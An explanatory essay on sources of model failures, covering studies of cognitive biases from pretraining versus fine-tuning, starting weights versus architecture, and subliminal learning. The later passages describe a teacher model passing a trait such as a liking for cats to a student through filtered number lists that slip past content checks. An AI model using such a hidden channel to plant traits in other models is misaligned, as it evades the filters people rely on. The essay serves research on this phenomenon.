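Chatbots are trained in at least two stages, so a failure caused by the data could come from either the pretraining text or the smaller set of fine-tuning examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination.

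They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and in another prompt they first asked whether the share should be above 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers and ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people typically do.

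If the biases came from the fine-tuning examples, models with the same examples should have similar bias scores. But scores were more similar among models with the same pretrained base. When models were grouped by base, two from different groups were on average 12% further apart than two from the same group. When they were grouped by fine-tuning data, the difference was only 4%. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

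The biases therefore grouped more by base model than by fine-tuning data, but both groupings were weak. On a standard measure of group separation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Much of the variation between models comes from other sources, including the random seeds.

Fine-tuning still had a large effect. On a test of whether believable conclusions distort judgements of logic, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the fine-tuning data was exchanged, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out the bias, while the base model influenced its direction.

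Itzhak and colleagues fairly summarize their results as showing that biases originate mainly in pretraining, but pretraining includes much more than text. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, and either could explain why their biases differ. The experiment is evidence against the fine-tuning data as the main source, but it doesn't show that the pretraining data are responsible. Testing this would require pretraining the same architecture on two datasets and fine-tuning both versions on the same examples, which the researchers considered too expensive.

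### Starting weights as a cause

A base model provides starting weights for fine-tuning. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked whether good starting weights can make up for an unsuitable architecture. They used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights, and a step size for each weight, that give good results on a new task after one step of gradient descent.

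One task was to recognise handwritten characters from 20 classes after seeing five examples of each, so guessing would score 5%. The table compares four small networks, trained for 200 steps from random weights, with networks trained for one step from meta-learned weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads its input in sequence.

| Network | Random start | Practice on all alphabets | Practice on ancient alphabets only |
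|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| Fully connected | 29% | 75% | 60% |
| Transformer | 12% | 90% | 55% |
| LSTM | 8% | 26% | 11% |

With random starting weights, the convolutional network learned far more than the transformer from the same examples. Better starting weights and step sizes removed most of that gap, which suggests that architecture was not the main cause. In a simpler task with coloured shapes, they reduced the difference between the best and worst architecture from 7 percentage points to 1. However, the LSTM still did badly on the characters. Architecture also mattered more when the models' earlier training was less relevant, and the transformer's accuracy fell sharply when it had trained only on ancient alphabets.

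The starting weights depend on data, because they contain what the network learned from its practice tasks. Changing those tasks changes the later failures. So when a fine-tuned model fails because of its starting weights, the original cause may be data from an earlier stage of training.

All four architectures also made enormous errors on modular arithmetic with moduli from 21 to 40 after training on moduli from 1 to 20. Their errors were much smaller when they were trained on odd moduli and tested on even ones. This suggests that the range of the training tasks caused the failure, although networks with random starting weights also did worse on the larger moduli.

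In language models too, the effect of training data can depend on the starting weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. They reported that this happens mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

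The trait has a data cause, because the student acquires it from the teacher's numbers. But a student with different starting weights could train on the same numbers and show no sign of the trait. Researchers who tested for a data cause by checking whether failures transfer between unrelated models would miss this cause.

Even the same starting weights aren't always enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined the method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction made from two narrow matrices:

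W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

In LoRA, the rank r limits how complicated the correction to the weights can be. In one experiment with Qwen2.5, the student named wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA eliminated the effect.

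The prompt also mattered. The students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions, and at rank 32 the figure dropped from 50% to 13% when the researchers left those instructions out of the test. Models with the same starting weights, trained on the same numbers, can therefore show the trait or not, depending on the fine-tuning method and the test prompt. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, which seems right for the open models they studied. It is less certain for the OpenAI models in the original work, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.
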